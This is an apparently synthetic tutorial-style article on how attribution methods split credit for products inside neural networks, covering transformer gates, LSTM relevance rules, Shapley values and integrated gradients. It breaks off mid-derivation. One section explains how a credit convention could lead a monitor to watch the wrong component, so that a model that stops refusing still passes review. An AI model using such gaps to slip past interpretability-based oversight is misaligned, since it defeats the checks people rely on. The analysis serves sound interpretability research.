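# Dividing credit for multiplicative interactions in neural networks, and whether the choice of rule changes safety conclusions

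## What does it mean to divide credit for a product?

Attribution means giving each part of a neural network, or each piece of its input, a number that measures how much it contributed to an output. Researchers use it to explain why a language model produced a particular word, and to find the parts of the model behind a particular behaviour. The number is also called an *attribution*, and anything that can receive one is a *component*, such as an attention head, a neuron, a weight or an input token (a word or piece of a word).

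When contributions add up to the output, each one's share is easy to read off. But language models also multiply internal signals, and a product has no obvious shares, so whoever designs an attribution method has to pick a rule for dividing it. Such a rule is a *convention*, because the model's function doesn't determine how to divide the credit. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, survey the main families of methods and conclude that none is free of assumptions. They cite a comparison by Krishna and colleagues of six methods on four tasks, where the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5 (1 would mean identical orderings). Products are only one source of that disagreement, though probably the one with the simplest arithmetic.

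### One product, worked through

Take y = g × v, with g = 2 and v = 3, so that y = 6. Call g the *gate*, because it controls how much of v gets through, and v the *signal*, because it carries the content. (Multiplication is symmetric. The labels come from the jobs the two numbers do in the rest of the model.)

An obvious way to measure a component's contribution is to remove it and see how much the output falls. Setting g to zero reduces y from 6 to 0, a loss of 6. Restoring g and setting v to zero also gives a loss of 6. The two losses sum to 12, twice the original output. Each loss correctly measures the effect of one removal, but they can't both be shares of the same 6 units.

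Credit for a sum is easy to divide. Suppose z = g + v, with g = 2 and v = 3. Removing g lowers z by 2 and removing v lowers it by 3, so the two losses add up to the full value of z, which is 5. Removing g would lower z by 2 whatever the value of v.

"Removing" a component means replacing it with a value that stands for its absence, called the *baseline*. The baseline here is zero, which is a common choice, but Sarpong and Commey also list the average over a dataset, a random sample from the data, and special references such as a blurred image. *Completeness* requires the attributions to add up to the output minus the output at the baseline. Single removals fail this requirement in the example because their attributions add up to 12 instead of 6.

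Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Distributing Synergy Functions*, set out the bookkeeping for the general case. Write F for the function, and g′ and v′ for the baselines. The *main effect* of g is the change when g alone moves from its baseline to its actual value, F(g, v′) − F(g′, v′). The *synergy* is what remains of the joint change after subtracting both main effects: F(g, v) − F(g, v′) − F(g′, v) + F(g′, v′). For a product this works out to

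gv − g′v′ = (g − g′)v′ + g′(v − v′) + (g − g′)(v − v′)

where the terms on the right are the main effect of g, the main effect of v, and the synergy.

With both baselines at zero, the main effects vanish and all 6 units are synergy. Now let the baselines be 1 and 1. The output starts at 1. Raising g alone to 2 gives 2, a gain of 1. Raising v alone to 3 gives 3, a gain of 2. Raising both gives 6, a gain of 5, so 2 units appear only when the factors move together. Other baselines give other accounts of the same multiplication:

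| Baseline (g′, v′) | Change to explain | Main effect of g | Main effect of v | Synergy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| (1, 1) | 5 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| (1, 0) | 6 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| (2, 0) | 6 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| (0, 3) | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 |

In the last two rows, one factor equals its baseline, so the other gets all the credit. A researcher can produce nearly the same split unintentionally by using averages as baselines. If a gate hardly varies across the data, its average is close to its value on any given input, so nearly all the credit goes to the signal.

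The table also shows why the losses added up to 12. The loss from removing a factor equals its main effect plus the synergy, so adding the losses for both factors counts the synergy twice. With baselines of 1, the losses are 3 and 4, which add up to 7, but the product changed by only 5.

Once the baseline is fixed, there is little to dispute in the decomposition itself. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn prove that only one full account of interactions satisfies completeness and some modest conditions (for instance, that a component with no effect on the function takes part in no interaction). The dispute is over how to divide the synergy. A method that reports one number per component has to assign the synergy to components, and Lundstrom and Razaviyayn characterise each method by how it does this. The Shapley value, a rule from cooperative game theory, splits the synergy equally between two factors,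 while some rules that pass credit backward through the network give it all to the signal. Completeness doesn't determine which division to use, because with zero baselines, attributions of 3 and 3, 0 and 6, or −4 and 10 all add up to 6.

### Where a transformer multiplies

The transformer is the architecture behind most current language models. It keeps a vector (a list of numbers) for every token of the text and updates these vectors layer by layer. Liu, Ranjan and colleagues (2026), in *Instella-MoE Technical Report*, describe a fully open model with 16 billion parameters that happens to contain all but the last of the products discussed below. They write the running state of a standard transformer as a plain sum of layer outputs:

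hₖ = f₁(h₀) + f₂(h₁) + … + fₖ(hₖ₋₁)

If each layer's output were a fixed quantity, we could credit each layer with the amount it adds to the total. The multiplications happen inside the layers.

**Attention** moves information between token positions. Each position gets three vectors, which the layer computes with learned matrices: a query, a key and a value. The attention score between position i and position j is

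scoreᵢⱼ = qᵢ · kⱼ / √d

where the dot means multiplying matching coordinates and adding the results, and d is the length of the vectors. High scores arise when features in the query line up with features in the key, as Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026) put it in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*. A function called softmax then turns position i's scores into positive weights sᵢⱼ that sum to 1, and these weights multiply the values:

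oᵢ = Σⱼ sᵢⱼ vⱼ

Here the attention weight is the gate and the value is the signal.

In the query–key product, both factors can also depend on the same upstream number. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with single numbers in place of vectors. Let the input be X = 3 and let the matrices multiply it by 4 and by 5. The query is then 12, the key is 15 and the score is 180. Setting X to zero removes the whole score, a loss of 180. A common shortcut estimates that loss by multiplying X by the gradient, the rate at which the score changes per unit of X. The estimate is 3 × (4 × 15 + 5 × 12) = 360, twice the actual loss, because the same double count now occurs within a single component, with X credited for the full score once through the query and again through the key.

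Some recent models put another gate on the output of attention. In Instella-MoE it reads

yₜ = Wₒ[σ(W_g xₜ) ⊙ ôₜ]

where ôₜ is the attention output, ⊙ multiplies coordinate by coordinate, and σ squeezes each gate value into the range from 0 to 1. The design comes from Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, who describe the gate as a dynamic filter that preserves or erases features.

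**Gated MLPs.** Between attention layers come feed-forward layers, or MLPs, which process each position separately. Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, replaced the usual version with products, among them SwiGLU:

MLP(x) = (Swish(xW) ⊙ xV) W₂

Swish is a smooth function that stays near zero for very negative inputs and roughly copies large positive ones, so the first half serves as the gate and xV as the signal. *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026) reports that SwiGLU is now standard in many open models, including Llama 3 and Qwen 3. Shazeer also tried a bare product, (xW ⊙ xV)W₂, without Swish. The prediction error (log-perplexity, lower is better) was 1.677 for the ordinary ReLU layer, 1.648 for the bare product and 1.636 for SwiGLU, so most of the gain came with the multiplication alone. In the bare product, W and V can be swapped without changing the function,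 so nothing in the function determines which half is the gate.

**Normalisation** keeps the numbers in a workable range. The common form, which *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization* (2019) introduced as a simplification of layer normalisation, divides a vector by its typical size:

yᵢ = γᵢ × xᵢ / RMS(x), with RMS(x) = √(mean of the xⱼ² + ε)

The γᵢ are learned constants and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The scale factor 1/RMS(x) depends on every coordinate, so everything that writes to the vector also rescales everything else. For x = (3, 4), ignoring the constants, the RMS is about 3.54 and the first coordinate becomes 0.85. Setting the 4 to zero lowers the RMS to 2.12 and raises the first coordinate to 1.41, even though the 3 hasn't changed. Edin and colleagues treat this as an interaction because ablating one component (removing it or replacing its value) amplifies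 the others.

**Mixture-of-experts layers** replace one MLP with many, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. Instella-MoE uses 6 of 64, plus two that always run. The routed part of the output is

Σₑ rₑ(x) Eₑ(x)

where rₑ is the router's weight for expert e and Eₑ is that expert's output. Each expert is itself a gated MLP, so the product has three factors. With a router weight of 0.5 on the running example, the output is 0.5 × 2 × 3 = 3, and the three single removals cost 3 each, 9 in all. The nesting has already defeated one attempt to separate the factors. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026), which studies how small language models represent true and false statements, divides a layer's effect into a gate part and a value part. In mixture-of-experts models that division had no counterpart for the layer as a whole: every expert has its own gate, and the two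 statements under comparison may go to different experts.

Even the sum that joins the layers is not safe from multiplication. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the report on a large open-weight model, replaces the plain addition with

Xₗ₊₁ = Bₗ Xₗ + Cₗ Fₗ(Aₗ Xₗ)

and computes A, B and C partly from the current state. What an early layer wrote now reaches the output through a chain of factors that other layers helped to set.

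### The same problem for causes in general

People argued about how to divide credit among interacting causes long before transformers existed. The geneticist Richard Lewontin, in *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* (1974, reprinted 2006), thought it absurd to ask how many inches of a man's height come from his genes and how many from his environment. If two men lay bricks, counting each man's bricks measures their contributions fairly. But if one mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, comparing the volume of mortar with the volume of brick measures nothing of interest. When causes interact, Lewontin wrote, it is "conceptually impossible to assign quantitative values to the causes of that individual event".

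*Apportioning causal responsibility* (1988, reprinted 2010), by the philosopher Elliott Sober, starts with a case where it makes sense to ask whether a particle's acceleration is due more to gravity or to electricity. One law gives the gravitational force from the masses, another gives the electrical force from the charges, and the two forces add. Each force has its own size before they are added, so each has a share of the total. The factors of a product also have their own sizes, but only the product is in units of the output.

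Biologists' standard way around the difficulty was to ask about variation in a population rather than about an individual. The analysis of variance writes an individual's deviation from the average as the sum of a genotype term, an environment term, an interaction term and noise. For a product of two independent factors, this is the earlier decomposition with the population averages as baselines. Lewontin objected that the result is local, because the variation it credits to one cause depends on how the other cause is distributed.

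The running example shows this. Suppose the gate takes the values 1 and 3 equally often, independently of the signal. If the signal takes the values 2 and 4 equally often, the output has a variance of 14, of which 9 comes from the gate's main effect, 4 from the signal's and 1 from the interaction. If the signal's values are instead −3 and 3, the variance is 45, of which 36 comes from the signal's main effect, 9 from the interaction and none from the gate's main effect. If the factors were added, the gate would contribute 1 in both cases. According to Lewontin, the analysis of variance recovers how the causes really work only when their effects are additive.

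Later philosophers have argued mostly about populations. Northcott (2006), in *Causal efficacy and the analysis of variance*, says it is widely accepted that neither genes nor environment deserves particular credit in a single case. Northcott grants that one of them may well be responsible for more of the variation across a population, but rejects the analysis of variance as the way to measure it. Attribution for one output of one model is a single case, so dividing credit there is less promising than dividing credit for variation across a population.

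Lewontin's verdict on shares also applies to neural networks. Lewontin wanted to replace shares with the norm of reaction, a table giving the outcome for every combination of genotype and environment. Nobody can measure this table for complex human traits, but anyone who holds a network's weights can compute any entry of the corresponding table. This helps predict what an intervention will do, but it doesn't determine the shares. We know the complete table for y = g × v, and there is still no fact about how many of the 6 units belong to g and how many to v. The table for a whole model is also far too large for anyone to read, which is much of the reason people want one number per component.

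### What counts as a safety conclusion

Lewontin was objecting to people who read high heritability as evidence that changing the environment would do little. A trait can be fully heritable in today's population and still respond to a simple environmental change. Otherwise, as Lewontin pointed out, inborn errors of metabolism would be incurable.

With attribution, people can similarly go from assigning a component a share of the credit to intervening on it. Edin and colleagues describe circuit localization, one of attribution's main uses, as isolating the components responsible for a specific behaviour. A *safety conclusion* is a claim of this kind about a behaviour such as refusal (declining a harmful request) or deception, which someone uses to decide what to edit, what to monitor or whether to approve a model. Not every safety conclusion depends on the convention for dividing credit. The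 claim that a component is responsible for a refusal may well depend on it, but the claim that setting a gate to zero stops the refusal on a particular prompt doesn't, because it reports the result of an experiment.

Suppose the 6 in the running example is a model's tendency to refuse a dangerous request. The gate g is the Swish half of one coordinate in a gated MLP and grows when the request looks dangerous, and v is the signal it multiplies. An engineer who wants to remove the behaviour can zero either factor and lose all 6 units on this prompt, though the side effects on other prompts may differ a good deal. The split matters more for monitoring. If the convention gives the gate no credit, the engineer will probably watch v, which can stay at 3 while g falls to zero. Similarly, a reviewer might approve an updated model because "the component responsible for refusal" has not changed. If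 that phrase referred only to v, the update could pass even though the model had stopped refusing.

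## How do backward propagation rules split a product?

In the refusal example, the engineer watched v because the convention gave the gate no credit. That convention comes from *layer-wise relevance propagation* (LRP), a family of methods that pass the model's output score backward through the network, layer by layer, to the input. Each method needs an explicit rule for every kind of operation in the network, so its convention for products is easy to find.

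### Passing relevance backward

The procedure first runs the model normally, which fixes the value of every neuron. The output neuron then gets a relevance equal to the output score. The procedure passes this relevance backward through the model, and at each operation a rule divides the incoming relevance among the inputs. A neuron that feeds several later neurons adds up the relevance it receives from them. The total relevance that a token or neuron receives is its attribution.

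Most of these methods aim for *conservation*, which applies completeness at every step, so that each operation passes on exactly as much relevance as it received. *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs* (Arras, Arjona-Medina and colleagues, 2019) compares this to the conservation of electric charge in a circuit.

For a sum, the basic rule divides relevance in proportion to the addends:

Rᵢ = (aᵢwᵢ / z) × R, with z = Σ aᵢwᵢ

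Inputs of 1 and 2 with weights of 4 and 1 contribute 4 and 2 to a neuron whose value is 6. If that neuron has a relevance of 3, the inputs get 2 and 1, in proportion to these contributions. In practice, a tiny ε in the denominator prevents division by numbers near zero. If the sum includes a constant (a bias), the constant also gets a share, which goes no further back because the constant has no inputs. An operation with a single input, such as Swish, usually passes all its relevance to that input. A product has two inputs but no addends whose sizes could determine the split.

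### Gradient × input counts a product twice

The simplest rule, *gradient × input*, needs no special treatment of products. It is the shortcut from the query–key example, and it multiplies each component's value by its gradient. Take y = g × v, with g = 2 and v = 3. Raising g by one unit raises y by 3, so g gets 2 × 3 = 6. Raising v by one unit raises y by 2, so v gets 3 × 2 = 6. The total is 12, twice the output. Single removals give the same double count because y is linear in each factor.

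Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *XAI for Transformers*, rewrote gradient × input as a relevance rule, which shows where it breaks conservation. For an operation with output y, the rule is

R(x) = (∂y/∂x) × (x/y) × R(y)

The factor in front of R(y) is 3 × 2/6 = 1 for the gate and 2 × 3/6 = 1 for the signal, so each receives the full relevance.

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) points out that an attribution doubles each time its path crosses a gated MLP. The paper explains that this happens because, with the scaling inside Swish held constant, doubling the input of a gated MLP quadruples its output. For any function like that, gradient × input adds up to twice the output. Dividing every attribution by the same factor at the end would not correct the doubling, because residual connections let some paths skip layers. A path through ten gated MLPs would be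 overweighted by a factor of 1,024 relative to a path that skips them all.

For normalisation, gradient × input assigns too little total credit rather than too much. Doubling the input leaves the output unchanged (apart from the tiny ε), so the credits sum to almost zero. In the earlier example, x = (3, 4), the first normalised coordinate was 0.85, but gradient × input gives +0.54 to the 3 and −0.54 to the 4, for a total of zero. Ali and colleagues prove the equivalent result for layer normalisation and call it a relevance collapse.

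### Rules for the gates of recurrent networks

The first rules specifically for products date from 2017 and 2018, when the LSTM (long short-term memory) was the standard network for text. An LSTM reads a sentence word by word and keeps a memory vector. Its gates are numbers between 0 and 1 that multiply other signals and so control what enters the memory, what stays and what leaves.

Arras, Montavon and colleagues (2017), in *Explaining Recurrent Neural Network Predictions in Sentiment Analysis*, proposed the *all-to-signal rule*:

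R_g = 0, R_v = R

With a gate of 2 and a signal of 3, the rule assigns all 6 units of relevance to the signal and none to the gate. The rationale is that the gate has already had its effect in the forward pass, by setting how much of the signal gets through. The gate therefore still influences how much relevance the signal receives. If a neuron adds 2 × 3 = 6 and 1 × 3 = 3 to make 9, the two signals are equal, but the first receives 6 units and the second 3 because the first gate was more open.

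A word in the sentence feeds both signals and gates, so it still receives relevance through the signals. In film reviews, Arras and colleagues found that "n't" counted as evidence against the label "very negative" when it came before "waste" and as evidence for it when it came before "worth". The rule can evidently credit a word that modifies other words, but it drops whatever that word contributed by opening or closing gates.

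In the 2019 chapter, Arras and colleagues added the argument that the inventors of the LSTM meant gates to control the flow of information, not to carry information themselves. But a trained gate may not work as its inventors intended. In the refusal example, the gate grows when the request looks dangerous, so its value carries the information a monitor needs.

The 2019 chapter traces two other rules to work from the same period. The *proportional rule* appeared in a study of machine translation and in RUDDER, a reinforcement learning method (one that trains a system by reward). It copies the rule for sums:

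R_g = g/(g + v) × R, R_v = v/(g + v) × R

The proportional rule splits the output of 2 × 3 into 2.4 and 3.6. But the factors aren't in the units of the output, so the split depends on their scale. The product 20 × 0.3 is also 6, yet the rule gives the first factor 5.9. A worse problem is that factors with opposite signs can nearly cancel when added, which makes the shares very large. With g = 2 and v = −1.9, the output is −3.8 and the shares are −76 and 72.2. Arras and colleagues had to raise the stabilising ε to 0.2 to keep this rule numerically stable, while 0.001 was enough for the others. They also tried a variant with absolute values, which avoids the cancellation but still depends on scale.

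RUDDER's other rule was the *even split*:

R_g = R_v = R/2

On 2 × 3 it gives 3 and 3. Nobody has to say which factor is the gate, and rescaling the factors changes nothing.

The all-to-signal rule became the preferred rule for LSTMs, partly because it did best of these rules in early word-deletion tests. *Evaluating neural network explanation methods using hybrid documents and morphological agreement* (2018) also cites earlier evidence that relevance propagation works poorly on LSTMs when gates are included. *Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations* (2019) calls the all-to-signal rule "signal-take-all".

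### What a Taylor expansion can justify

Arras and colleagues also derived the all-to-signal rule mathematically in 2019, using a framework called deep Taylor decomposition. A first-order Taylor expansion replaces a function by a flat approximation around a chosen reference point. For a product with reference values g̃ and ṽ, we can write the expansion as

gv = ṽ × g + g̃ × v + (a remainder)

The first term serves as the gate's share and the second as the signal's. The remainder holds the constant part of the approximation together with its error. For 2 × 3, different reference points give:

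| Reference (g̃, ṽ) | Gate's term | Signal's term | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| (0, 3) | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| (2, 3) | 6 | 6 | −6 |

Arras and colleagues choose the nearest point at which the function is zero. An LSTM gate is a sigmoid, which approaches zero but never reaches it, so the product is zero only when the signal is. This leads to the rule in the first row, which gives the signal all the credit. The first-order approximation is exact if the signal enters the product unchanged. In a standard LSTM, the signal first passes through tanh, which flattens out at 1, so the approximation can be far off. For an input of 2, tanh is 0.96, but the first-order term treats it as 2.

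Their chapter lists a derivation of this kind for only one of the four gate rules, all-to-signal. *AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues, 2024) later derived the even split from the same framework by taking the actual values as the reference, as in the last row. Each factor first gets 6, and dividing the remainder of −6 equally between them reduces each share to 3. The paper also derives the rule from Shapley values with a baseline of zero and generalises it to N factors, each of which gets 1/N. A product of router weight, gate and signal would then split into thirds, although a method that takes the factors two at a time would give different shares.

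Both derivations are correct, and they disagree because they start from different reference points. The 2019 argument for its reference point also depends on the kind of gate. If both factors can reach zero, the zero nearest to (2, 3) is (0, 3), and the same reasoning would give all 6 units to the gate. Swish, the gate function in most current MLPs, is zero when its input is zero, so the argument no longer shows that the signal should get all the credit. The argument carries over better to attention weights, which softmax keeps positive.

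### Attention: frozen or split

Relevance propagation was already being applied to transformers while LSTMs were still common. *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019) used it to score attention heads in translation models, propagating relevance back only to the heads, not to the input. According to Achtibat and colleagues, the early versions for transformers didn't conserve relevance in matrix products and could become numerically unstable at the softmax.

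Ali and colleagues solved the problem in 2022 by treating the attention weights as constants. Attention then becomes a weighted sum of values, and the rule for sums applies:

R(vⱼ) = (sⱼvⱼ / o) × R, with o = Σ sⱼvⱼ

The all-to-signal rule applied to attention is called *frozen attention*, or CP-LRP in later papers such as *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (2025). For example, if two positions have attention weights 0.75 and 0.25 and values 4 and 12 (single numbers for simplicity), each product is 3 and the output is 6. Each value receives 3 units of credit, and the weights receive none, nor do the queries and keys that produced them.

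The method of Achtibat and colleagues, AttnLRP, applies the even split instead. It first divides the 6 units between the two products, 3 each, and then halves each portion, so that every value and every weight gets 1.5. The 3 units on the weights still have to travel back through the softmax to the scores aⱼ. For that step the rule is

R(aⱼ) = aⱼ × (R(sⱼ) − sⱼ × ΣR(s))

Scores of 1.10 and 0 produce the weights 0.75 and 0.25. The first score gets credit of 1.10 × (1.5 − 0.75 × 3) = −0.82, and the second gets 0. The negative sign makes sense because raising the first score would move attention from the value 12 to the value 4 and lower the output. The query–key product is then split evenly too, so the first position's query and key each get −0.41.

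Conservation fails at the softmax, where 3 units of relevance go in and −0.82 come out. Softmax produces positive weights even when every score is zero, so Achtibat and colleagues accept this and attribute the missing relevance to a built-in constant. Their softmax rule is gradient × input for that layer, as noted in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025). The loss can be large in practice. When Cascone, Fraenza and colleagues applied AttnLRP to three models that process video and sound in *How Audio-Visual LLMs Build Their Words* (2026), the scores on input positions accounted for a median of only 18–33% of the output score.

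Unlike rules that freeze attention, AttnLRP can credit components that shape the attention pattern. Freezing attention gives zero credit, by construction, to any component that acts only through queries or keys, however much it affects the output.

### Writing a rule by detaching

Ali and colleagues also showed how to implement their rules in a few lines. Software for neural networks computes gradients automatically, and it has a command, detach(), that marks a number as constant. The number keeps its value in the forward pass, but its gradient is zero. Running gradient × input on a model with some numbers detached amounts to choosing a propagation rule. With square brackets around the detached parts, all four rules come from rewriting y = g × v in ways that leave its value at 6:

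| Rule | Expression | Gate | Signal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | g × v | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| All-to-signal | [g] × v | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Even split | ½ (g × v) + ½ [g × v] | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Proportional | 0.4 (g × [v]) + 0.6 ([g] × v) | 2.4 | 3.6 | 6 |

In the third row, only half the product responds to changes, so the gate's gradient falls from 3 to 1.5 and its credit from 6 to 3. Replacing 0.4 and 0.6 in the last row with any other two numbers that add up to 1 would still conserve relevance.

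Rezaei Jafari, Montavon and colleagues (2024), in *MambaLRP*, wrote the even split in the form of the third row. Mamba is an alternative to the transformer that carries a running state along the text and multiplies the result by a gate. They found a "spurious doubling" of relevance at this gate and removed it by detaching half of the product. They also considered detaching the gate alone, which is the all-to-signal rule. They preferred halving because it did better in their tests and shrinks both routes through the product by the same factor, which keeps the direction of the original gradient. They ruled out detaching the other factor because that would have cut off the part of the model that carries information over long distances.

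MambaLRP uses the even split for one kind of product and the all-to-signal rule for two others. In those two, it freezes one factor. Swish multiplies its input x by a sigmoid of x, and MambaLRP freezes the sigmoid. It also freezes the input-dependent numbers that control how the running state updates.

### When one component feeds both factors

In the earlier query–key example, gradient × input gave the input X a credit of 360 for a score of 180, with 180 coming through the query and 180 through the key. Edin and colleagues correct this by dividing the gradient by the number of factors, so each route carries 90 and X gets 180, the true change. Their method, Gradient Interaction Modifications (GIM), applies this division where attention weights multiply values, where queries multiply keys, and where the gate multiplies the signal in an MLP. They note that the division matches the even split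 in AttnLRP.

Any conserving rule would have worked in this example. Sending all the relevance through the key and none through the query also gives X 180. The split affects a component's credit when different components feed the two factors, but not when that component supplies both factors entirely.

Edin and colleagues acknowledge that their correction, dividing by 2, is too coarse when a component contributes more to the query than to the key. This can happen in a real model, where X is the sum of the outputs of many attention heads and MLPs. If a component supplies the whole query and none of the key, removing it eliminates all 180 units. The plain gradient correctly estimates 180, because nothing was counted twice, but the correction halves the estimate to 90.

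Halving the gradient can also mislead when a component feeds both factors equally. If a component supplies a tenth of the query and a tenth of the key, removing it lowers the product from 180 to 0.9 × 0.9 × 180 = 145.8, a loss of 34.2. The plain gradient gives 36 and the corrected one 18, so the plain gradient better predicts the effect of removing a single small component. The advantage of the corrected figures is that they add up to 180 over all components, while the plain ones add up to 360. Edin and colleagues keep the division because it improved their method's scores in most of their tests.

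### Current methods mix conventions

Most current methods use the even split for gated MLPs but differ on attention. *RelP* (2025) uses relevance propagation to find circuits in language models. It applies the even split only in Qwen2 and Gemma 2, the only models it studies that have multiplicative gates. It has no special rule for attention, so it presumably uses the plain gradient there. Cascone and colleagues use the even split in MLPs and freeze attention.

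| Method | Attention weight × value | Query × key | Gate × signal in the MLP |
|---|---|---|---|
| CP-LRP (Ali and colleagues) | all to value | no credit | no rule proposed |
| AttnLRP (Achtibat and colleagues) | even split | even split | even split |
| *RelP* | no special rule | no special rule | even split |
| GIM (Edin and colleagues) | even split | even split | even split |
| MALT (Cascone and colleagues) | all to value | no credit | even split |

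The product in normalisation is the only one that all five handle the same way. They treat the scale factor as a constant, which is the all-to-signal rule again.

Some recent software makes the choice of split less visible. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) defines rules for elementary operations instead of whole layers, so a new architecture needs no new rules as long as it uses known operations. But a general rule for multiplication doesn't distinguish the gate from the signal, so it fits more naturally with an even split than with all-to-signal. Cascone and colleagues describe Dual Path Attribution, a 2026 method that instead uses adjustable weights to divide attention's credit between the values and the query–key side. At the default weights, its rules match AttnLRP's.

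Cascone and colleagues give the best recent argument for halving in gated MLPs. Both factors are computed from the same vector, which is a sum of parts written by earlier components. They prove that, with the sigmoid inside Swish held constant, halving gives each part its Shapley value. Suppose the gate is 2 and the signal is 3, so their product is 6. Part A supplies 1.5 of the gate and 1 of the signal, and part B supplies the rest. Alone, A would produce 1.5 × 1 = 1.5, and B would produce 0.5 × 2 = 1. The remaining 3.5 appears only when both are present, and the Shapley value divides it equally, so A gets 3.25 and B gets 2.75. Halving gives the same result because it assigns 3 units of credit to each factor, and A receives three quarters of the gate's credit and one third of the signal's. Under the all-to-signal rule, A would get 2 and B would get 4.

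They also tested how much the choice matters by varying the gate's share in every MLP from none to all, in five steps, on nine models. Their method, MALT, credits each word of a video caption to the video, the audio, the prompt and the text generated so far. The absolute shares changed, most for the generated text and for the part of the score that belongs to none of the four sources. In the main comparison, video still contributed more than audio in every model at every setting. The percentage of words credited more to audio than to video changed by at most 8 points.

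For this question, which concerns broad groups of tokens, the split inside the MLPs hardly mattered. The result gives less reassurance about attention, because the attention weights were frozen at every setting. In an MLP, the gate and the signal are computed from the same vector. An attention weight depends partly on the query at the current position, while the value it multiplies may come from a different token, so moving credit between the weight and the value can also move it between tokens.

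## How do Shapley values and path methods split a product?

Unlike relevance propagation, Shapley values and path methods need no explicit rule for products. They treat the model, or part of it, as a function, move its inputs from the baseline to their actual values, and credit each input with the changes in output that its movement produces. This still splits every product, but the split depends on the convention chosen for moving the inputs.

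### Averaging over orders

The *Shapley value* comes from a 1953 paper by Lloyd Shapley on dividing what a group of players earns together. Put the players in a random order and let them join one at a time. A player's share is the average, over all possible orders, of how much the total rises when that player joins. In a neural network the players are components, and joining means switching from the baseline value to the actual value. With n components, the share of component i is

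φᵢ = (1/n!) × Σ [output just after i switches on − output just before]

where the sum runs over all n! orders. For y = g × v, with g = 2, v = 3 and baselines of zero, there are two orders:

| Order | Gain when g switches on | Gain when v switches on |
|---|---|---|
| g, then v | 0 | 6 |
| v, then g | 6 | 0 |
| Average | 3 | 3 |

With baselines of 0, the factor that switches on first adds nothing to the product, because the other factor is still 0. With baselines of 1, g = 2 and v = 3, switching on g adds 1 or 3 depending on the order, and switching on v adds 2 or 4. The Shapley values are the averages, 2 for g and 3 for v. Each factor gets its main effect (1 for g and 2 for v) plus half of the 2 units of synergy.

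John Harsanyi showed in 1963 that, in general, the Shapley value shares each synergy equally among its members. A synergy among k components appears only when the last of them switches on. In a random order, each of the k is equally likely to be last, so each gets 1/k of the synergy on average. *Can We Faithfully Represent Masked States to Compute Shapley Values* (2021) gives the full algebra. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) points out that when the output is a product of d features that each average zero, each feature gets 1/d of the output, whatever its own value.

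The usual defence of the Shapley value is that it is the only rule that satisfies four axioms. These are completeness, additivity (the attributions for a sum of two functions are the sums of the attributions), dummy (a component that never changes anything gets nothing) and symmetry (two components that always add the same amount get the same credit). Kumar and colleagues stress that the rule is unique only because it has to satisfy all four at once. In the product, each factor adds 0 when it comes first and 6 when it comes second, so by symmetry each gets 3.

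Without symmetry, many more rules are possible. *Beyond Shapley Values* (2025) describes the Harsanyi set, which contains every rule that divides each synergy among its members using non-negative weights that add up to 1. The all-to-signal rule gives the gate a weight of 0 and the signal a weight of 1. Anyone who thinks gates and signals do different jobs has a reason to reject symmetry here, which the argument for equal shares depends on.

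### Integrated gradients

Shapley values take a lot of computation. An image of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 inputs, and going through all 10,000! orders is infeasible. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) proposed *integrated gradients*, which typically takes 20 to 300 gradient computations.

They were also trying to fix a fault in gradient × input. Imagine a model whose output rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so x gets no credit, although it caused the whole rise. Integrated gradients moves all the inputs together along a straight line from the baseline x′ to the actual input x, and averages the gradient on the way:

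IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

In the running example with zero baselines, the path passes through the points (2α, 3α), where α is the fraction of the distance covered. The gradient for g equals the current value of v, which is 3α and averages 1.5, so g gets 2 × 1.5 = 3. The gradient for v averages 1, so v also gets 3. Gradient × input uses only the final gradients, 3 and 2, so it gives each factor 6 and counts the product twice. Averaging the gradients along the path removes this double count. The attributions always add up to the total change in output because they include every small change along the path.

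The formula comes from a cost-sharing method that Robert Aumann and Shapley published in 1974. In that setting, the function gives the cost of a joint project for any combination of demands, the baseline is zero demand, and each participant's attribution is their share of the cost.

*The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) relates the two methods. If we cut each input's movement into m small steps, treat every step as a separate player and compute Shapley values, the result approaches integrated gradients for smooth functions as m grows. This happens because the paths traced by random orders of the steps stay closer to the straight line. The number of steps makes no difference for g × v, where each factor gets 3 for any m, but it matters when a factor appears more than once.

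### Factors with exponents

For x²y at x = 2 and y = 3, with zero baselines, the output is 12. All of it is synergy, so the Shapley value gives 6 to each input. Integrated gradients multiplies each input by its average gradient along the straight path from the baseline. At a fraction α of the way along that path, the gradient for x is 2xy = 12α², which averages 4, so x gets 2 × 4 = 8. The gradient for y is x² = 4α², which averages 4/3, so y gets 3 × 4/3 = 4.

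The same calculation works for any monomial, meaning a product of powers such as xᵃyᵇ. Along the path, the gradient for x is α^(a+b−1) times its final value, a·xᵃ⁻¹yᵇ. The average of α^(a+b−1) between 0 and 1 is 1/(a + b). Multiplying by x gives

IG for x = a/(a + b) × xᵃyᵇ

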